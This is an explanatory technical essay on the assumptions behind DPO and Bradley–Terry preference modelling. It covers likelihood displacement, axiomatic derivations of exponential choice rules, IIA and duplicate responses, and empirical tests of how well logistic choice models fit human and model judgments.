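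The two rules nearly agree when success is rare, because 1 − s is then close to 1. If we subtract 5 from both rewards, both rules give C about a 62% chance of winning. They differ most near certain success. D has a reward of 0 and always succeeds, so it would win every recorded comparison under independent testing, whereas Bradley–Terry gives it a 62% chance against C. Independent testing therefore requires the actual success rates, not just a likelihood proportional to exp(r/β).

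Drawing one response and discarding failures describes a sampling program, not a person comparing two answers side by side. Independent testing better describes a rater who checks each answer against a standard, such as whether code runs, and prefers the one that passes. It can also account for strict and lenient raters, because if a strict rater lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount for both answers, the difference between the two log-odds doesn't change.

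But in this example both answers pass or both fail 47% of the time. If the rater must choose and flips a coin in those cases, C wins with probability ½ + (s_C − s_B)/2. This happens to be 0.62 here, but it is linear in the success rates. A developer could instead let raters declare a tie, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts DPO to such data.

Many comparisons involve no pass mark. A rater who decides which of two emails is more polite probably forms an impression of each and picks the better one. Wang and colleagues point out that if each impression is the reward plus an independent Gumbel-distributed error, the choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Bradley–Terry can therefore be right for this kind of rater without an optimality variable.

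The rule affects what DPO learns. If raters test both answers independently, the reward that fits their choices is the log-odds of success. At β = 1, DPO then multiplies each reference probability by s/(1 − s), which makes C 1.32 times as likely as B. Conditioning on success instead multiplies each reference probability by s, which makes C 0.82 times as likely as B. DPO recovers the posterior given success only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithm of the success rate as the reward.

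### When both responses become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one, an effect called likelihood displacement. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. Suppose a rater prefers C to B, and training lowers C from 0.15 to 0.10 and B from 0.30 to 0.02. At β = 1, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.10. The remaining 0.88 can go to A and D in any proportion. If it all goes to A, the average reward drops from −1.375 to −1.83.

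*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked 100 pairs during DPO training of GPT-2 Medium. Between epoch 1 and epoch 1,000, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap widened from 11.7 to 128.6, so training improved the measure that DPO optimises. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that both log-probabilities can also fall in Pythia-410M.

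The decline also tends to persist. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. *ACPO* (2026) found a milder decline in models that handle images and text. The chosen responses' implicit reward rose from zero, then fell back to about +2, so they lost only part of their gain. The rejected responses' implicit reward fell to −25.

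Correct training should produce some decline. If both responses in each pair come from π_ref, the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over all of them is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which can't be positive, so the chosen and rejected averages can't both rise. For the reward-tilted distribution at β = 1, the overall average is −0.23. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a stronger version of this argument, which concludes that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. That follows only if the chosen responses are typical samples from π_ref. This condition may roughly hold when developers have first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend when the original reference model is unavailable.

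The loss of probability is harmful when that probability goes to bad responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that it can move to responses with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it less safe. The problem came mainly from pairs whose two responses had similar internal representations, and filtering out those pairs prevented it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports other proposed causes, including the initial fine-tuned model, limited model capacity and a "squeezing effect", in which probability shifts towards the response that was already most probable.

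A calculation supports the explanation based on similarity. If every response had its own adjustable score, a DPO step on the pair C and B would raise C's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged. With a change of 1 in each score, C's probability would rise from 0.15 to 0.38 and B's would fall to 0.10. In a step on a single pair, the chosen response's probability would always rise. A neural network uses the same parameters for many responses, so a step that lowers B's probability can lower C's too.

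IPO has the same freedom, so Bradley–Terry is not the cause. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, only two of which appear in the data. IPO's loss fixes the ratio between those two, but infinitely many policies have that ratio, with any amount of probability on the third. The KL exponential is also correct, since the formula for the best policy covers every response. The mistake is to assume that a policy matching the formula on the recorded pairs will also match it on all other responses. Asadi, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this gap explicit in *C2-DPO* by deriving the DPO loss from a different problem whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. They prove that the best policy for that problem tends to lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response.

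The choice of penalty can still worsen or reduce the damage. Huang and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the learned reward overrates an answer that never appears in the data. With their formula at β = 0.1 and n = 10, where n sets how rare that answer is, DPO raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.94 and cuts that of the most common answer from 0.50 to 0.06. With the same mistaken reward, χPO raises the most common answer's probability to about 0.72. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO* also changes the penalty, to one that acts more strongly on a chosen response as it loses probability. Under that penalty, only 4.21% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch continued to lose it.

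## Arguments for an exponential link between reward and choice

DPO's two exponentials rest on assumptions, one about how raters choose and the other about the right penalty. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have derived both kinds from simpler premises, without an optimality variable.

### Consistent choices from a menu

Suppose a diner orders soup twice as often as salad when a restaurant offers only those two starters. If the restaurant adds melon, the diner will sometimes order it, but we might still expect them to order soup twice as often as salad. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed as an axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. This condition is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

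Luce proved that if choices satisfy the axiom, every option i has a strength v_i, and the probability of choosing it from a menu S is its share of the total strength:

P(i from S) = v_i / Σ_{j in S} v_j.

Yellott (1977) explains in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that choices determine the strengths only up to a common multiplier. If the four responses have strengths of exp(r), a rater who sees all of them picks D 47% of the time, C 29%, B 17% and A 6%. A rater who sees only D and C picks D 62% of the time, but the odds of D against C are the same in both cases.

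Luce's formula contains no exponential. We can write any positive number as an exponential, so if we define a response's reward as the logarithm of its strength, the formula becomes exp(r_i)/Σ exp(r_j), which is Bradley–Terry when there are two options. That definition is harmless for a reward model, which gets its scores from choices. But the axiom doesn't determine how strength depends on a reward measured in some other way. For example, someone who chooses between sums of money with probabilities proportional to the sums takes $20 over $10 two thirds of the time. These choices satisfy IIA, with strengths that are linear in money.

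Random utility theory explains the exponential by random variation in a person's impressions of the options. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone suggested that each option makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks the option with the strongest impression. He assumed that the variation was normally distributed. Holman and Marley later showed that Luce's formula follows exactly if each impression is a fixed value u_i plus independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, for which P(noise ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)).

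We can picture Gumbel noise as a race between alarm clocks. If clock i rings at random with an average rate of exp(u_i), the chance that it rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, exp(u_i)/Σ exp(u_j). Minus the logarithm of clock i's ringing time is u_i plus Gumbel noise, and the earliest ring gives the largest of these values. Option i therefore has the same chance of making the strongest impression as clock i has of ringing first.

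Yellott showed that some other noise distributions also give Luce's formula for choices between two options, but only the Gumbel distribution does when people also choose among three. The economist Daniel McFadden had independently proved a weaker result in 1974, that only the Gumbel gives Luce's formula for menus of every size if the noise meets an extra assumption.

Yellott's argument for Gumbel noise in people's impressions starts from a choice between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If a host puts out k identical servings of each drink instead of one, the chance that a guest takes coffee should not change. With normal noise it does change, because the best of many impressions varies less than a single one, so the favourite drink gains as k grows. With Gumbel noise, the best of k impressions has the same spread as a single one and is higher by log k for every drink,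 so the probabilities stay the same.

The argument assumes that the noise is independent for each identical cup. If a guest's mood raised or lowered every cup of coffee together, adding cups would leave the choice probabilities unchanged for any noise distribution, so the argument would no longer single out the Gumbel distribution. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, remark that economics and psychology have no clear justification for this distribution.

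### Changing a distribution as little as possible

Another group of arguments starts from a prior distribution and asks how to revise it. Suppose we know that a model's responses followed π_ref, and then learn only that their average reward is now −0.913. Many distributions fit that fact. In 1980 Shore and Johnson argued that a sensible method for picking one should meet four conditions:

1. It gives a unique answer.
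2. The answer does not depend on the coordinates we use.
3. We get the same answer whether we treat separate subsets of outcomes one at a time or together.
4. We get the same answer whether we treat independent information about independent systems one system at a time or jointly.

They concluded that the only such method is to minimise KL divergence from the prior. With a known average reward, this gives the reward-tilted distribution π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, where the average determines β. An average of −0.913 gives β = 1.

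*Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016) explains where the logarithm comes from, using the third condition to narrow down the quantity to be optimised and the fourth to fix its exact form. But Shore and Johnson's proof used more than their fourth condition. According to *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025), it treats any two disjoint systems as independent, even when we have no information that they are. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) calls this a hidden assumption that Shore and Johnson made inadvertently.

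Without that assumption, the conditions allow a family of methods. *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) shows that when all outcomes start out equally likely, we can maximise (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)) for any positive q. Maximising the usual entropy is the case where q approaches 1. At q = 2, the probabilities are linear in the reward. Here are the results for the four responses with equal priors and a required average reward of −0.5.

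| Response | Reward | Usual entropy | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| B | −1 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| D | 0 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The two methods give similar results here, but if we require an average above about −0.39, the q = 2 method gives A zero probability, whereas the exponential never gives any response zero probability. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) describes a long debate over these alternatives. Pressé and collaborators objected that the alternatives can introduce biases that the data do not justify, and read the fourth condition in the stronger way. The exponential is therefore a reasonable default when we have no evidence of dependence, but consistency alone does not require it. A developer's position also differs somewhat from the one Shore and Johnson describe, because the developer isn't told the trained model's average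 reward in advance but sets it by choosing β.

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) derive the KL penalty from the cost of making a decision. They assume that narrowing down the possibilities has a cost that depends only on the probability of what remains, rises as that probability falls, and adds up over successive steps. Under the reference policy, for example, C and D together have probability 0.2, and D has a quarter of that. Narrowing the four responses to C or D and then to D must cost as much as going straight to D, which has probability 0.05. Only a logarithm satisfies this requirement in all such cases. Here, log 5 + log 4 = log 20, or 1.61 + 1.39 = 3.00. Averaging this cost over a decision-maker's choices gives the KL divergence, and weighing it against expected reward gives the reward-tilted distribution.

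They illustrate the cost with a gas molecule in a box. Pushing the molecule into a fraction p of the box at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p. Turning over a coin and turning around a train may involve the same amount of information, but the train takes far more energy, so each system has its own conversion factor between information and effort. The axioms don't fix this factor, which becomes β.

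The doubtful premise is that cost depends only on probability. Ruling out 95% of the candidate answers takes a moment if the rejected ones all contain a swear word, and perhaps days if they all contain a subtle error in a proof, but under the axioms both tasks have a cost of 3.00. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) notes that people often treat the KL term as a generic proxy for processing costs. It also reads the term more literally, as a limit on how much information can pass through a channel to whatever carries out the action. Neither reading obviously describes fine-tuning, where the cost depends on hardware and training time.

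Matějka and McKay study a chooser who doesn't know what the options are worth and can pay to find out, such as a firm that decides how long to interview job candidates and what to ask them. The chooser can gather any kind of information, at a cost proportional to the expected reduction in entropy. This is roughly a fixed price per yes-or-no question. If option i is actually worth v_i, the best strategy chooses it with probability

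P_i⁰ exp(v_i/β) / Σ_j P_j⁰ exp(v_j/β),

where β is the price of information (they write λ) and P_i⁰ is the probability of choosing option i averaged over everything it might have been worth. This has the form of the reward-tilted distribution, with P⁰ in place of the reference policy. The weights are equal, which gives Luce's formula with exponential strengths, when the chooser has no way to tell the options apart beforehand.

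This account suits a hurried rater who skims two long answers, and it explains the rater's mistakes without Gumbel noise. It justifies the KL penalty less well, because P⁰ is part of the chooser's best strategy, while π_ref is whatever pretraining and fine-tuning produced. Matějka and McKay say that their results "depend crucially" on measuring the cost of information by entropy.

### Pitis's split between chance and choice

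None of these arguments was designed for reinforcement learning, where the exponential policy conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory of rational decisions. In that theory, a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes, so a coin flip between two outcomes worth 0 is also worth 0. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus of β times the policy's entropy, so an agent that picks between the same two outcomes with equal probability gets a value of log 2, or 0.69, at β = 1.

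Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. The ordinary averaging rule applies to what the environment determines but not to what the agent chooses, because an agent that is still free to choose may be better off than one that has to accept the result of a coin flip. The entropy bonus is the value of that freedom. Levine's repair makes the same separation as a later correction, whereas Pitis builds it into the axioms.

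The agent's choices must satisfy two conditions. *Policy IIA* requires the odds between two actions to depend only on the difference between their values. This is stronger than Luce's axiom, and it excludes the person whose choices were proportional to sums of money. *Value IIA* requires the probability of an action to depend only on how much value the menu would lose without that action. Pitis adds that better actions must have higher probabilities, and that improving an action must never lower the menu's value.

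The exponential comes from Policy IIA. Let ψ(d) be the odds in favour of an action whose value is higher by d. The odds of D over B must equal the odds of D over C times the odds of C over B, so for any two differences

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂).

Suppose ψ(d) = 1 + d instead. D is better than C by 0.5, and C is better than B by 0.5, so each of those odds is 1.5 and their product is 2.25. But D is better than B by 1, so the rule gives odds of 2 for that pair. The only increasing functions that make the product equal the direct odds for every pair of differences are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(d/β) with β > 0.

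Value IIA then determines the value of the menu. Pitis compares the result of adding actions in different orders and shows that removing an action with probability p must lower the menu's value by −β log(1 − p). That value is therefore β log Σ exp(Q/β), which equals the policy's average value plus β times its entropy.

This is a strong assumption, as Pitis acknowledges. If we apply it to the four responses with no reference policy and β = 1, the menu is worth 0.75, although its best response is worth only 0. Adding a copy of D raises the value to 1.13. An agent might reasonably value a choice between different options, but it is hard to see why a second copy of the same answer should add any value. Pitis also assumes that choice is valuable, and the axioms do not explain why. For language models, Policy IIA matters more, because it alone determines the form of the policy.

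The version with a reference policy instead requires the log-odds between two responses to equal their log-odds under π_ref plus their reward difference divided by β. Pitis presents this condition as the corresponding generalised form of IIA. It is equivalent to Luce's formula with strengths π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The routes to the exponential are less independent than Pitis assumes in treating their number as evidence of its importance. Luce's axiom ignores any relationship between options, the Gumbel argument gives each option independent noise, and Shore and Johnson's proof treats separate systems as independent. An objection based on related options therefore applies to several of the arguments.

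Sensible agents can also violate IIA. Thompson sampling does, and O'Donoghue and colleagues found that it explores much better than soft Q-learning. In Pitis's example, action a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, action b is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, and action c is always worth 3. When only a and b are available, a is chosen in three of the four possible cases, so the odds of a over b are 3 to 1. Adding c removes the case in which a is chosen with a value of 2, so the odds fall to 2 to 1.

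### Pairs, and the missing temperature

The functional equation needs three options. With only two, each pair of responses appears on only one menu, so its odds can't be compared across menus using Luce's axiom, and any increasing function of the reward difference satisfies Policy IIA. The normal curve, for example, gives odds of 2.24 for a reward difference of 0.5 and 5.30 for a difference of 1. The exponential rule would require the second number to be 2.24², or 5.02, but a dataset of pairs can follow the normal curve without violating IIA.

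Human feedback for language models usually consists of pairwise comparisons, and IIA does not establish Bradley–Terry for such data. We have to assume separately either that odds multiply across pairs, so that the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, or that the same raters would satisfy IIA if they saw three responses at once. Whether people's judgments follow the logistic curve is an empirical question.

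None of the arguments determines β. Pitis points out that multiplying every reward and β by the same number leaves the policy unchanged, so we can infer only their ratio from choices. Tuning the scale of the reward model and the KL coefficient separately is therefore redundant, because both adjust the same ratio, and a claim about the "right" temperature is meaningless until we fix the units of reward.

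In preference training, the raters' consistency sets the units of reward. Suppose a second group of raters is noisier, which halves the fitted rewards of the four responses to −1, −0.5, −0.25 and 0. With β still at 1, the best policy gives D a probability of 0.094 instead of 0.157. The responses are as good as before, but the model moves less towards the best one because the raters were less consistent.

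### Ten paraphrases and one other answer

IIA has a problem with near-duplicates. The economist Gerard Debreu raised it against Luce's axiom in 1960, and it later became famous as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Suppose a commuter takes the train half the time and the bus half the time. If the company adds a second bus that differs only in colour, IIA implies that the commuter takes each of the three with probability one third. The train's share falls from one half to one third, even though the new bus gives the commuter no reason to take the train less often.

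Language makes duplicates easy to produce. Pitis imagines a model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of the same answer. The exponential policy gives each response the same probability, so the paraphrases together get 91% and the remaining response gets 9%.

That calculation has no reference policy, and adding one can remove the problem. If π_ref gives the ten paraphrases a combined 50% and the other answer 50%, equal rewards leave that split unchanged at any temperature. Duplicates therefore cause no distortion as long as the reference policy divides probability sensibly between meanings. Bradley–Terry and its extension to more than two options lack this safeguard when they model raters' choices, because they contain no prior weights.

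*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) shows how this can reverse what a reward model learns. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of message, 40% prefer another, and everyone is indifferent between messages of the same kind. If raters choose among two messages of the popular kind and one of the other, the popular messages get 30% each and the unpopular one gets 40%. A reward model that assumes IIA can match these shares only by scoring the unpopular message higher, by log(4/3) ≈ 0.29. With one message of each kind, it would score the popular message higher by 0.41.

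A better starting model makes this failure more likely, because raters then see more popular messages that compete with one another. In the setting that Xu and colleagues analyse, raters see four messages at a time and the starting model produces the popular kind 80% of the time. Reward learning and DPO then both end up producing only the unpopular kind unless at least about 66% of people prefer the popular one.

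They also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions that led it to choose the informative kind about 70% of the time. When each query contained one answer from each model, the reward model predicted about 70% of test choices correctly. When each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model favoured the GPT-3.5 answers. This is expected if the three GPT-4 answers split the 70%, because each then gets about 23% while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The experiment used simulated raters, and Xu and colleagues report one prompt in detail, although they say that other prompts gave similar results.

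Reward learning and DPO have this problem only when raters compare three or more responses, so the usual pairs avoid it. Some other methods have it even with pairs. One is inclusive learning, which is meant to make a model's output reflect the range of preferences in a population. With the same 60–40 split, it trains the model to make each popular message 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one. If there are 10 popular messages and 100 unpopular ones, the model produces a popular one only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word a long answer than a short one.

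Voting theorists use IIA for a different condition: adding a candidate should not change how a group ranks the existing ones. RLHF can violate this condition even though the fitted reward model satisfies Luce's version of IIA for any fixed set of scores, because the scores depend on which comparisons are in the dataset. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF gave nearly all the probability to the majority's favourite of two options, then switched to the other one when the researchers added a third.

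Pitis recommends nested logit, which McFadden developed in 1978, as a remedy for near-duplicates. It groups similar responses into nests, chooses a nest, and then chooses a response within it. Each step uses an exponential, but the temperature β within a nest can be lower than the temperature τ between nests. A nest has value β log Σ exp(r/β), so ten equally good paraphrases count as 10^(β/τ) separate answers. If the two temperatures are equal, they count as 10 answers and again get 91% of the probability. If β is half of τ, they count as 3.2 answers and get 76%. As β approaches zero, their share falls to 50%.

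Nested logit also fits the three-message example. With a very low temperature within nests, a reward difference of 0.41 in favour of the popular kind reproduces the choices of 30%, 30% and 40%. But someone has to decide which responses belong in the same nest, which is difficult when two answers share most of their content but differ in one important fact. Pitis describes RLHF with nested logit as an open direction for research.

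Rational inattention handles exact duplicates without nests. A chooser who already knows that two buses are equally fast gains nothing by investigating both, and treats them as one option. Another possibility is to weight the data differently. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Procaccia and colleagues that a weighted form of maximum likelihood is robust to cloned responses.

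### From a menu to a single response

All these arguments describe how to divide probability among alternatives, but defining the optimality variable requires a probability of success for each response on its own. In its absolute form, p(O=1 | y) = exp(r(y)), the exponential likelihood implies that response A, whose reward is −2, succeeds 13.5% of the time, whatever other responses exist.

Luce's strengths cannot supply that number, because multiplying them all by the same constant leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Gumbel noise gives the probability that a response beats particular rivals, so the result depends on the rivals. For D, it is 62% against C alone and 47% against all three others. The arguments of Shore and Johnson, Matějka and McKay, and Pitis all lead to probabilities that add up to 1 over the available options, but success rates need not add up to 1.

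Ortega and Braun come closest. Their first theorem, which concerns single events, implies that an event's probability is exp(−cost/β), where cost is the cost of bringing the event about. If we defined a response's reward as minus the cost of turning that response into a success, its success rate would be exactly exp(r/β). But the reward would then just be β times the log of the success probability, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of inoffensive text. A reward fitted to people's comparisons does not measure this cost.

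We could also try to model success as a choice in which a rater either accepts a response or takes a fixed alternative with reward r₀. Luce's formula with exponential strengths then gives an acceptance rate of exp(r)/[exp(r) + exp(r₀)], or σ(r − r₀). This rate is logistic and approaches an exponential only when the response is much worse than the alternative. With r₀ = 0, the acceptance rates of A, B, C and D are 12%, 27%, 38% and 50%, so D is 4.2 times as likely to succeed as A, compared with 7.4 times under the exponential.

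The choice axioms do support a weaker claim. Suppose we want the posterior given success to satisfy the generalised form of IIA, with log-odds that shift by the reward difference divided by β. Bayes' rule then requires the exponentiated-reward likelihood, p(O=1 | y) = c exp(r(y)/β) for some constant c. But because we derived this likelihood from the policy we wanted, it gives no independent reason to want that policy.

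The constant c cancels when we condition on success, but not when we condition on failure. At β = 1, D always succeeds if c = 1 and succeeds half the time if c = 0.5. After a failure, the probability that the response was D is zero if c = 1 and 3% if c = 0.5, and the probability that it was A is 63% or 55%, respectively. To learn from failures, a developer therefore needs actual success rates, which none of these axioms provide.

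## How well the exponential choice model fits real judgments

The axioms do not settle whether Bradley–Terry fits comparisons of two responses, so evidence for it has to come from data on how people choose. A developer who uses the model must also decide what its scores measure. The best-known experiments with human raters are about that decision, and they keep the logistic curve.

### What people compare

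In robotics and games, raters usually watch two short segments of behaviour and pick the better one. The usual model puts the sum of each segment's rewards inside the exponential. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care about how good the decisions were. In one of their examples, the first segment ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and in the second a car escapes the same wall with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because only the scrape incurs a penalty, but most people would probably prefer the second.

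One proposed model predicts preferences from regret, which measures how far a segment's actions fall short of the best ones available. At each step, regret is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where V*(s) is the highest expected total reward attainable from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the highest attainable after taking action a there. The chance of preferring one segment to another is a logistic function of how much lower its total regret is.

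To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and usually loses a small amount for each move. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, taught them these rewards as sums of money, and asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.69 for coin-flipping, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the recorded answer. No model could have reached zero loss, because people could also answer "same", and the loss on each such answer is at least 0.69.

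Regret predicted people's choices better, but both models used the same logistic curve with a freely fitted scale, so the comparison doesn't test the exponential. Knox and colleagues' main theorem doesn't depend on the exponential. It shows that unlimited regret-based preferences identify the best policies as long as people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people choose instead of changing the model. They displayed each segment's summed reward to 39 people, its regret to 43 and neither to 42. Each display made people's choices fit the corresponding model significantly better. Real developers can't display these numbers because they don't know the true rewards, but training groups of ten people to calculate either summed reward or regret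 also improved the fit. When people trained in one game and then judged another, only the training in summed reward carried over, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate. Even so, untrained people followed regret more closely than trained people followed summed reward.

Changing only the question had smaller effects. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeated their tests without the logistic curve, counting how often people chose the segment that the target quantity favoured. How well a choice model fits therefore depends partly on the instructions raters receive.

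For single-turn text, the choice between regret and reward makes no difference. The regret of a complete response is the best available reward minus the response's own reward, which gives 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 for the four responses. The best available reward cancels when we compare two responses, just as β log Z(x) did in DPO. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives the general condition, which is that both segments must start in the same state and run to the end of the task, with no randomness in between. Two agent transcripts that break off halfway through a task do not meet this condition.

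### Logistic or normal

The closest alternative to the logistic curve is the normal curve that Thurstone assumed, which statisticians call the probit model. The two are hard to tell apart. If people choose D over B 73.1% of the time, and B over A equally often, the logistic curve predicts that they will choose D over A 88.1% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 89.1%. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 4,000 judgments of D against A, even if we knew the other two rates exactly.

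Rankings of chatbots come closer to this because people compare the same competitors many times. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) analyses 1,374,996 comparisons of 129 chatbots, an average of about 400 for each pair compared. The data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors judge two chatbots' answers side by side. The paper fits 30 models, all built on the logistic curve. The reason given for choosing the logistic is that its heavier tails fit real data better, but the paper cites a 2001 paper for this claim and does not test it.

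The logistic and normal curves differ most in the tails. If we scale them to agree at a reward difference of 1, then at a difference of 6 the worse response wins about once in 400 comparisons under the logistic curve and once in 9,000 under the normal. A few careless clicks would be enough to make the normal curve fit badly.

Ties are a more obvious misfit, since Bradley–Terry gives them a probability of zero and 20.4% of the Arena comparisons ended in one. Extended models add a parameter for how readily judges declare a tie, but in the paper, a single parameter shared by all pairs was not enough.

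### Whether a response has one score

If each response has a single score and an increasing curve converts score differences into choice probabilities, choices must satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*: if people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The logistic and normal models both require this, so a violation rules out both, and testing for it can't show which curve fits better.

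*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested the condition on language models' own preferences, including those of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B on the moral dilemmas in the Moral Machine dataset, and rejected it for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. This failure is a direct concern when developers use a language model in place of human raters, but people may behave differently.

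Human preferences can also form cycles. Raheja and Pochhi explain that this happens when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A rater might prefer one answer to a second for its accuracy, the second to a third for its clarity, and the third to the first for its brevity.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when every member's ranking is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) describes a model in which a single chooser can produce the same kind of cycle by drawing one of several consistent rankings at random each time.

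Pairwise data can also hide how raters disagree. If half of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common. But B is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of a third of raters in the second. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying such a mixture of raters requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise preferences.

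### A separate rationality for each comparison

Bradley–Terry uses the same curve for every comparison, although raters are more reliable on some questions than on others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let the steepness of the curve vary:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(b [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]).

The number b is the rationality parameter, written β in the paper. This β multiplies the reward difference instead of dividing it, and it describes the rater, not the KL penalty. For each comparison, a language model estimates the probability p_bias that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as relying too heavily on the first piece of information. The method then sets b = σ(k(θ − p_bias)), where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply b falls as p_bias passes θ. This puts b near 1 for choices that look sound and near 0 for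 those that look biased.

The main test used about 29,000 multiple-choice problems designed to reveal 29 kinds of bias. Horter and colleagues paired the correct answer to each problem with the answer a biased person would give, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 42.4% of test questions correctly before training on these labels. It scored 67.6% after training with a variable b and about 1.7% after training with a fixed b. When the simulated labels were evenly split, the scores were 82.7% with the variable b and 47.9% with the fixed one.

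A fixed b could not have solved the problem. If 75% of labels favour the biased answer, Bradley–Terry gives it a reward advantage of (log 3)/b, or 1.10/b. Changing b scales this advantage but cannot reverse it. If b is instead 1 whenever the rater chose correctly and 0.1 whenever the rater chose the biased answer, the best fit puts the correct answer ahead by 1.64. At this ratio of labels, the correct answer comes out ahead whenever b for correct choices is more than three times b for biased choices.

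The variable b is a weight on the evidence, because it depends on which answer the rater chose. With a reward difference of 1.64, the formula gives the correct choice a probability of 0.84 and the biased choice 0.46. These sum to 1.30, so they cannot both be probabilities for one rater's choice. The improvement comes from the language model that detects bias. The final model gained over 80 percentage points over a fixed b for the 21 kinds of bias detected with more than 85% accuracy, but at most 1 point for the four kinds detected less than 55% of the time. The experiment shows that discounting suspect labels can help a great deal, but not that real raters follow a logistic curve of varying steepness.

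### A truthful judge and a distorted forecast

Bradley–Terry training can distort a model's probabilities even when the judge never makes a mistake. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast what happens when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past an obstacle. The judge was also simulated. Each push could end in one of 12 events, such as the cube reaching its target without touching the obstacle. They ran every push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and positioning error to get the exact frequency of each event.

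The accurate forecaster was then trained further on comparisons. For each comparison, the simulator drew an actual outcome, and the judge picked whichever of two candidate events was closer to it. The Bradley–Terry loss was −log[p(winner)/(p(winner) + p(loser))], where p is the forecaster's probability for an event. This is the DPO loss with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

The probability that the model assigned to events that never occurred in any of the 80 simulations of a push rose from 0.8% to 39.0% in one main run and 43.1% in the other. Most of these events were possible in principle, but four were physically impossible, such as the cube falling below the table and ending up on top of it. Those four received between 17 and 21 percentage points. When Shi and colleagues removed them and retrained the model, it still assigned 27 to 30 percentage points to events that never occurred.

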